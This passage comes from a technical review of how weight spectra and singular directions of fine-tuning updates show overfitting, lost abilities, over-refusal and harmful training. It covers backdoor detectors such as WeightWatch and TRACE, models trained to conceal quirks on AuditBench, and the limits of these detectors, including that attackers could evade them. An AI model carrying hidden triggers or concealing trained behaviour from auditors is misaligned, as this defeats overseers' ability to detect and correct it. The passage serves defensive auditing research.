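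Trap counts separate the phases better, but a digit network trained with weight decay also developed two traps in layer 1 and one in layer 2. Its test accuracy dipped only slightly and then held steady. A single trap in layer 2 therefore accompanied a collapse in one case and almost no damage in another.

The trap counts at peak accuracy are also uncertain. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), an earlier version of the work, lists one trap per layer at the peak in one table and none in another. The 2026 version lists none. If one per layer were correct, layer 2 would have had as many traps at peak accuracy as after the collapse.

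Prakash and Martin conclude that four rival measures miss the collapse. Two of them do seem to. The share of inactive units kept rising as it had before, and the effect of deleting 10% of the weights stayed small. The other two are less clear:

- **Entropy of the weights, −Σ|w| ln|w|.** In 2025 Prakash and Martin reported that it fell sharply during the collapse. They discounted this because earlier work had linked such a fall to better generalisation.
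- **Norm of all the weights.** In a repeat run with smaller starting weights, it averaged 17.5 before the network generalised, 16.8 around peak accuracy and 27.6 after the collapse.

A few very large weights would raise the norm, lower the entropy and create traps. In the first layer of one collapsed digit network, the largest weight had a magnitude of 14.8, about 90 times the standard deviation of the starting weights. In a matrix of that shape, a weight of about 20 standard deviations would be enough to create a trap.

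The singular directions of the unshuffled weights give better evidence of memorisation. The first layer's strongest input direction, drawn as an image, looked like noise early in training, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and the digit 8 after the collapse.

### Traps in language models

In a later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) extend the method to a GPT-2-style transformer. They trained the model on invented facts and tested whether it could combine two of them to answer new questions. Traps appeared around when the test loss was lowest, and their number grew as accuracy declined.

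They also rescaled the weights to check that traps do not simply track weight size, and the pattern held. But multiplying a matrix by a constant moves its eigenvalues and the fitted edge by the same factor, so it cannot create or remove a trap. The traps could still come from a few weights that grew larger than the rest.

There is much less evidence from large models. In February 2026 Prakash and Martin reported that OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b had unusually many layers with α below 2. They also mentioned traps but showed only the α values, and they did not measure whether either model had overfitted. OpenAI has not published the pretrained versions of these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether post-training caused the low values.

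By May, Prakash and Martin had accepted that some traps are harmless. To distinguish these from harmful traps, they propose feeding the model random inputs and measuring how much its output probabilities change when they remove a trap. A large change shows that the trap affects the model, but removing a useful direction would also change the output, so the method needs checking against accuracy on held-out data. A trap's concentration in a few coordinates was only a weak indicator of harm.

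Ordinary fine-tuning makes a handful of passes over its data, not 2 million, so Chen and colleagues' 20-pass maths run would be a more realistic test. Counting traps after each pass would show whether they appear when accuracy on new problems levels off.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the spectrum of every RLVR update in its experiments had one large singular value, then a rapid drop and a nearly linear decline. It attributes most of the gain in reasoning to the top direction, which holds only a small part of the energy. A square noise matrix with one planted direction has a spectrum of much the same shape. If all RLVR updates share this shape, it cannot distinguish overfitted runs from healthy ones.

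### Low α in LoRA updates

Martin has also applied α to low-rank adapters (LoRA). In 2024 he observed that when a layer was weakly correlated in the base model, meaning it had a high α, its LoRA update had a low α. He took this as a sign that the adapters had overfitted.

An estimate of α from a low-rank update uses very little data. A rank-16 update has only 16 nonzero eigenvalues, and one of them serves as the cutoff, which leaves at most 15 for the fit. The standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√k for k eigenvalues, or 0.26 when α is 2 and k is 15. The 95% interval then runs from about 1.5 to 2.5, which includes both "overfitted" and "well trained" values.

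Shuttleworth and colleagues' results suggest that LoRA may also lower α whether or not the model overfits, because multiplying its two trained matrices exaggerates an update's strongest directions. One could test Martin's interpretation by training adapters of the same rank on the same number of tokens, repeating the data more often for some than for others, and checking whether α tracks the loss on held-out text.

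### Protecting the strongest directions

Narrow training can also damage abilities that a model already had. Jin and colleagues linked this forgetting to rotation of the singular directions, and a follow-up, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tries to prevent it. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss for each weight matrix:

λ‖Uₖᵀ ΔW Vₖ‖²_F

Uₖ holds the k strongest output directions of the starting matrix, and Vₖ holds the k strongest input directions. The penalty is λ times the energy of the part of the update that connects these input directions to these output directions. λ is 1 and k is 768, so in a 4096×4096 matrix the penalty covers 3.5% of the possible connections between input and output directions.

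This block was chosen because it is unusually sensitive. In the first attention layer, it contained about 5% of the connections but about 20% of the energy of the loss gradients, four times the average per connection. The other 80% lay outside the protected block.

Despite its name, the method does not penalise all rotation. If it protects only the strongest direction of the earlier matrix with singular values 10 and 5, it fully penalises the update that strengthened this direction without turning anything. It does not penalise the update that turned the input directions by 8 degrees and the output directions by 4, because that update connects a protected direction to an unprotected one. With k = 768, the penalty discourages the top 768 directions from mixing with each other or changing in strength, but the space they span can still turn.

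The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on maths reasoning, then tested them on six maths benchmarks and six others covering knowledge, instruction-following, truthfulness and safety. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Maths: start | SFT | SFT with penalty | Other: start | SFT | SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
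| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty beat plain SFT in all six comparisons, but outside maths the gains were only 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6 points. The 3B model still lost about three quarters as much performance as it did with plain SFT. These averages are also noisy. With one sampled answer per question instead of four, Llama's gain outside maths was 3.6 points. The one-sample scores on MMLU-Pro are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that this test had only 70 questions.

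After a further round of reinforcement learning, the models trained with the penalty scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher outside maths in all three cases. This is better evidence that the penalty helps, though modestly.

The evidence that reduced rotation caused the benefit is weaker. The penalty kept the strongest directions closer to their starting positions, but a rival method preserved more of the other abilities in both Qwen models, even though the models' internal activations drifted further from those of the starting model. That method weights each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. It also taught the models less maths, which may be why it did less damage. Isolating the role of the strongest directions would require protecting an equally large block of weaker ones and comparing the results.

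### Holding a model too close to its start

The same paper comes closest to testing over-constrained training, because the researchers also varied the number of protected directions. Protecting all of them penalises the whole update to a square matrix. The scores outside maths are based on one answer per question.

| Protected directions | Llama 8B, maths | Llama 8B, other | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 7B, other |
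|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 256 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| 768 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 2,048 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| All | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| No training | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |

With every direction protected, Llama gained 0.6 points in maths instead of 8.1. Qwen also learned less, but it kept nearly all its other abilities. A developer who cared mainly about those abilities might prefer the tightest setting, so whether a constraint is excessive depends partly on the model's intended use.

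A tight constraint on training should keep the weight update small, but so would a low learning rate or a short training run. The size of the update alone therefore cannot show that a constraint caused a poor result.

A KL penalty acts on the model's answers, so it constrains the weights less directly. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* uses the same bound as Zhu and colleagues, in which a limit on the KL divergence caps the size of the update. It compares two adapters that start from the strongest pretrained directions, one scaled by their singular values and one not. The unscaled adapter caused much less KL divergence, and the paper infers that its update was smaller. The bound doesn't guarantee this, because an update with a higher cap can still be the smaller one. The bound also gives no information about the shape of the update's spectrum.

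*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varies the KL penalty. Dividing the penalty's strength β by the round number in each round of training gave notably better results than keeping it fixed. Keeping β fixed but measuring the divergence from the latest model instead of the original worked better still.

In theory, both methods reach the same optimum if each round runs to completion. In the earlier example, where the right answer started at a probability of 0.1% and β was 1, one round raises that probability to 0.27%, while ten rounds raise it to about 96%. The fixed penalty had therefore limited the model's improvement, which the researchers could tell from the reward without looking at the weights.

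Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights with and without a KL penalty, but only by counting the unchanged ones. A direct test would be to train one model with several values of β and compare both the spectra and the harm. No such study seems to exist yet.

### Refusals and lost diversity

Excessive refusal may be especially hard to detect from a spectrum, because updates with identical singular values can produce either appropriate or excessive refusal. Suppose a rank-1 update pushes the model towards refusing in proportion to a request's component along some input direction, and the model refuses when the push exceeds 0.7. Let the vector (1, 0) represent a harmful request and (0.6, 0.8) a harmless one that resembles it.

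| Input direction of the update | Push from harmful request | Push from harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The model refuses only the harmful request when the update's input direction is (1, 0), but refuses both requests when it is (0.8, 0.6). Each update has a single nonzero singular value of 1, so any measure based on singular values is the same for both. A useful test would have to compare the input direction with the model's activations on harmless requests.

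Altaf's experiment with scrambled preference labels supports the same conclusion, since the rank measures barely depended on whether a model had learned the preferences. Excessive refusal might affect the spectra more than those preferences did, but none of the spectral studies described so far tested this by varying the amount of refusal data.

The evidence on lost diversity has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues tracked the decline in diversity during training, and Altaf found that shrinking an update could raise pass@k, but neither found a spectral sign that would have predicted the decline.

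### How to test a spectral warning sign

A valid test would compare runs that have the same starting weights, optimiser settings and number of steps, and differ only in the constraint. To study narrow fitting, for example, one run could make 20 passes over 1,000 examples and another could make one pass over 20,000 similar examples. Both runs see 20,000 examples, counting repeats, so any difference comes from repetition.

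| Fault | What to vary | Harm to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fit | Number of different examples, at equal steps | Gap between accuracy on training problems and new ones |
| Lost abilities | Number of protected directions | Fall in scores on unrelated tasks |
| Hold too tight | Strength β of the KL penalty | Reward lost compared with the best β |
| Excessive refusal | Share of harmless prompts with a refusal as the example answer | Refusals of new harmless requests, at equal refusal of harmful ones |
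| Lost diversity | Strength of a training bonus for varied answers | pass@256 and number of distinct answers |

Researchers should run each setting with several random seeds to compare the effect of the constraint with ordinary variation between runs. They should also keep the weights in 32-bit precision and include a noise baseline of random updates with the same size and shape as the fine-tuning updates.

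The measure should beat noise, but any trained update might do that, so the measure should also predict harm better than the update's norm does. In the repeat run on digits, the norm rose along with the trap count, so a norm-based warning might have worked just as well.

Finally, the researchers should fix the measure and its warning threshold using some model families, then predict the harm in others before seeing any behavioural results. If half of 20 new models were over-constrained, someone guessing at random would classify at least 15 correctly only about 2% of the time. The 20 models would have to come from separate training runs, because checkpoints from one run are too similar to count as independent.

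Even a measure that passed could raise many false alarms. Suppose 5% of released models are over-constrained, and the measure catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 45 that are over-constrained and 95 that are not, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

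## Identifying what a fine-tune taught from its weights

In the refusal example above, two updates had identical singular values, but only one made the model refuse a harmless request because their input directions differed. If directions carry this kind of information in real models, an auditor could use them to learn what a fine-tune taught without seeing its training data, which developers rarely publish. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested this idea in *Watch the Weights* with a method called WeightWatch.

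### From an update to an alarm

WeightWatch needs the fine-tuned model, its starting model and a large sample of ordinary conversations. It has five steps:

1. Subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones in each layer's attention output matrix and down matrix. These two matrices write directly into the vector that one layer passes to the next.
2. Decompose each update and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 directions per layer.
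3. Run the fine-tuned model on the ordinary conversations. For each token, compute the cosine between every direction and the model's activation, the vector that leaves the layer.
4. Record the lowest and highest cosine seen for each direction.
5. Flag a later input if any token falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

Like the rank-1 updates described earlier, each direction of an update moves a matrix's output along an output direction, in proportion to the input's component along a paired input direction. Suppose the model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger has a large component along the input direction, it may move the activation further along the output direction than any ordinary text has.

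Zhong and Raghunathan use a simple case to explain why the singular directions of a weight change should reflect the training data. If training uses the same input x at every step, each step changes the matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at the matrix's output. The steps add up to −η(Σg)xᵀ, which has rank 1. Its input direction is the direction of x, and its output direction is the direction in which training moved the matrix's output for x. Real training uses many inputs, and a singular direction may blend several of them.

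After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction, so the false-positive rate across t directions is at most 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. It keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5% for each set. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs and because of the 0.01 margin.

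### Backdoors and forgotten topics

The tested models had a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. The table shows how many triggered prompts WeightWatch had flagged before the model answered and by the end of the answer.

| Training | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four backdoors | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
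| All weights, one trigger or a required pair | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights, two alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| RLHF with poisoned data, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The 93% is better than it looks because all the misses came from checkpoints at steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors were fully established at around step 250.

The failure with LoRA is harder to explain. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to trigger words that also appeared in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with rarer words, WeightWatch flagged 53% of prompts before the answer, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%.

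Detection also depended on how well the backdoor had been trained. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models with all weights fine-tuned had been trained on inconsistent data and wrote incoherent text. WeightWatch flagged 38% to 82% of their triggered prompts before the models answered, depending on the trigger type. The figures in the table come from models retrained on cleaner data.

Two comparisons suggest that the directions of the update matter. In the first, the researchers measured how far each prompt's activations had moved from the starting model's in the five RLHF models. A threshold on this distance caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, but it also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. Distance cannot separate the effects of safety training and the backdoor because both moved the activations a long way. In the second, the researchers decomposed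 the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the starting weights. This caught every triggered prompt in two models but only 6% to 7% in two others, which was below the false-positive rate of about 10%.

WeightWatch was less consistent on models that developers had trained to forget a topic. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of questions about harmful content in another, but only 36% in a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False positives stayed below 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could evade it.

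### Auditing OLMo, Qwen and Llama

To audit a model without a suspected fault, the researchers looked for the texts that activate each direction most strongly. They ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised ten of the conversations with the highest cosines, and ten of those with the lowest, in at most ten words. The table gives the share of directions whose descriptions contained certain words.

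| Word | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Math or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Step | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Translate or translation | 3.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, although OLMo and Llama had almost the same share of emoji directions.

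OLMo's training data is public, which allows a stricter check. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of its post-training examples, and three directions were linked to them. Two directions were linked to marketing, which made up 4% to 6%, and none to politics, which made up 2% to 4%. Zhong and Raghunathan say that training data may not change a model's behaviour, and point out that OLMo remained poor at maths despite training on it. This is plausible, but it means a missing direction is weak evidence about what was in the training data.

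The audit also cannot find behaviour that never appears in the conversations. If no conversation contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor's direction may be among the 1,160 without anyone recognising it.

Another way to audit a fine-tune is to keep only the strongest direction of each matrix's update and question the resulting model. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained with LoRA to have a quirk and conceal it. A second model read the answers and made ten guesses. It identified the quirk in 85% to 98% of cases when the quirk had been taught through documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% when it had been taught through example conversations. The document-trained models had also admitted their quirks much more often before they were trained to conceal them (59% against 10.5%), so the gap may reflect what the models could report about themselves more than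 the shape of their updates.

### Recognising a training objective

An auditor who has examples of good and bad fine-tunes can train a classifier on their weights. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) does this with 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from SFT on good answers. Fourteen came from DPO with the preferences reversed, eight on harmlessness and six on helpfulness. Ten more were built from differences in activations, without training, and four came from a pilot study.

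Paul used three groups of features from each query and value update:

- **Size:** the norm and the largest singular values.
- **Shape:** stable rank, effective rank and similar measures.
- **Direction:** the cosines between the update's strongest output directions and those of an average good adapter.

The classifier perfectly separated good adapters from bad ones in a test set of 11, giving an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. But all the good adapters in this comparison were trained with SFT and most of the bad ones with DPO, so the classifier could have been detecting the training method.

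Comparing the two kinds of DPO adapter avoids this problem. The AUC was again 1.00, but with only five test adapters, three of one kind and two of the other. A random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and differed mainly in how long they had trained on 200 examples, so the classifier may have identified a particular training run instead of its objective.

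Direction features had the largest weights in the classifier, on average ten times those of shape features and thirty times those of size features. The pilot study also showed that an average over a whole adapter can reveal little. After 600 steps of reversed DPO, the model's behaviour had diverged the most, but the adapter's norm, effective rank and stable rank were all within 4% of the average for good adapters.

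The classifier did not transfer to the adapters built without training. It gave all of them lower risk scores than any DPO adapter. But these adapters had reduced the model to repeating tokens, so the failure is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on other methods that work. Paul did not test a second base model.

The link to harm is also weaker than the title suggests. Models with reversed harmlessness training complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the good adapters, and the risk score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance across 24 adapters. But nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, and a score that only distinguished the 10 SFT adapters from the 14 DPO ones could reach 0.85. The classifier also gave high scores to the adapters with reversed helpfulness training, which complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests.

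### Small amounts of harmful data

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. Their method, TRACE, compares a fine-tune's whole update with those of reference fine-tunes. They trained up to 16 references for each of three behaviors: answering harmful requests, refusing them, and doing ordinary tasks. They averaged the harmful updates into C and the other two kinds, with equal weight, into N. TRACE then finds the non-negative numbers a and b that bring aC + bN closest to the unknown update, and its score is a/(a + b). If the best fit is 0.2C + 0.6N, the score is 0.25.

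The researchers varied the share of harmful examples in the training data from 0% to 100%, and the score had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with that share in each model. The next table compares TRACE with four other methods by AUC. The harmless models had learned either ordinary tasks or refusals to the same harmful prompts.

| Method | 5% harmful, against ordinary | 100% harmful, against ordinary | 5% harmful, against refusal | 100% harmful, against refusal |
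|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Adapted WeightWatch | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| CANARY, with 30 test prompts | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The size and shape of an update could be used to detect large amounts of harmful training, but detection was close to chance when 5% of the examples were harmful. TRACE remained accurate at 5%, and at 1% it still distinguished harmful fine-tunes from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.72. The same references also worked on Llama and Qwen models trained on 10,000 varied examples, of which up to 10% were harmful.

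Directions may still be informative despite WeightWatch's poor result, because Bao and colleagues tested a reduced version of the method. They removed the activations and compared only the spaces spanned by the updates' input directions. When two models train on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse, these directions should be similar, because the prompts largely determine them. The adapted method also cannot distinguish an update M from its opposite −M, because both have the same input space. TRACE distinguishes them by summing the products of the two updates' matching entries, which gives a negative number for M and −M. In a LoRA update, every input direction is also a combination of the rows of A, which start as random numbers.

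CANARY is the only method in the table that runs the model. It measures how far one middle layer's activations on 30 fixed prompts move from the starting model's, so it has the same weakness as the distance measure that Zhong and Raghunathan tested. Bao and colleagues also had to rebuild it from a written description. Running the model on harmful questions might work much better.

TRACE had an advantage too, since its references included the fault it was meant to detect. With its original references, its AUC for backdoored models was 0.23, so it usually ranked them as safer than clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored references per model raised this to 0.72. The comparison with refusals is also weakened by the fact that all the refusals came from eight fixed templates. TRACE might partly detect varied answers as opposed to repeated ones, although this would not explain its success against ordinary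 fine-tunes.

Across 300 checkpoints, the score also rose with the success rate of attacks designed to make the models comply, with rank correlations from 0.72 to 0.93. Much of this association reflected the type and length of training. When Bao and colleagues controlled for both, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18.

### When singular values are enough

A detector may need almost no information about directions to catch some backdoors. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) computes five statistics for each of the four attention updates in a single layer. Four depend only on singular values: the largest value, the norm, the largest value's share of the total, and the entropy. The fifth, kurtosis, measures how many extreme entries the update contains. A classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters correctly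 classified all 100 test adapters, half of which were backdoored, in each of three model families.

The backdoored updates were more concentrated, as expected if a backdoor links one trigger to one response. Size was the least useful single feature, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65, while the largest singular value's share reached 0.75 to 0.83. The best feature in Llama, with an AUC of 0.98, was kurtosis, which is not a property of the spectrum.

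By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of an update's norm perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. Which statistic is useful evidently depends on how the adapters were trained.

Bao and colleagues' comparison included a spectral method that used the same five statistics as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier, but on two matrices instead of four. It performed close to chance when 5% of the data was harmful. The classifier's perfect score may therefore be specific to the backdoors in its test. Those backdoors used the same two types of trigger as the training set, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not show that their classifier would recognise a new type.

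### Concentrated and evenly spread signals

Gupta gives a theoretical reason why a spectrum might reveal a harmful fine-tune without any labelled examples. In the earlier example from Gupta's paper, a signal stood out when it occupied one direction of a square update, but not when the same energy was spread evenly over 16 or more directions.

The general limit follows from the threshold for a single direction. Let τ be the signal's total energy divided by the average energy of a noise direction, and c the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side. A signal spread evenly over r directions has an energy of τ/r in each, which must exceed √c, so it is visible only if

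r < τ/√c.

An uneven signal can still be visible at high rank if one of its directions is strong enough.

The theorem separates harmful updates from harmless ones only if harmful updates are concentrated and harmless ones of equal energy are spread out. Gupta presents this as an untested assumption and writes that the separation is "empty" if harmless updates are concentrated too. Misaligned rank-1 adapters are only weak evidence that harmful updates are concentrated, because they show that a concentrated update can cause misalignment but not that training without a rank limit produces one.

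Altaf's measurements contradict the second half, at least in small models, because even training on Wikipedia produced updates far more concentrated than noise. An alarm triggered by any strong outlier would therefore probably also go off for ordinary fine-tunes.

Harmful updates might still be more concentrated than harmless ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found such a difference for backdoors, but in LoRA adapters. Gupta excludes these adapters because LoRA fixes their maximum rank and leaves no noise for a signal to stand out from. A proper test would train all the weights of one base model on harmful and harmless data with the same recipe, scale the two updates to the same norm, and compare their strongest directions.

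### What values, directions and activations can identify

Singular values indicate how strongly a model was trained and how concentrated the change was, which can help an auditor who already knows the kind of training. Among Paul's adapters with reversed harmlessness training, the norm predicted harmful compliance with a rank correlation of about 0.99, and both rose with the number of training steps. But an adapter trained on something else could have the same norm and be harmless.

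Directions can distinguish objectives when there are reference fine-tunes to compare them with, even if the match is weak. In Llama, the direction separating harmful from harmless updates under LoRA had a cosine of only 0.006 with the corresponding direction under full fine-tuning, but that is about 150 times what chance would produce for the roughly 670 million weights involved. TRACE scores based on LoRA references still put the fully fine-tuned models in nearly the right order.

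To learn what an unfamiliar direction does, one has to observe the model processing text. A direction in the weights need not match the direction in the activations that controls the behaviour, because later layers transform a matrix's output. Gupta cites a study of broadly misaligned models in which the two directions had a cosine of about 0.04. Paul reports similarly low values, at most 0.098, but they mean little because they compare the output directions of query and value matrices with the activations passed between layers, which belong to a different space.

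An auditor who suspects a particular fault can train reference models for it and examine the suspect model's weights without running it. If the fault is unknown, the auditor also needs text that brings it out, and an ordinary sample of conversations is unlikely to contain a secret trigger.
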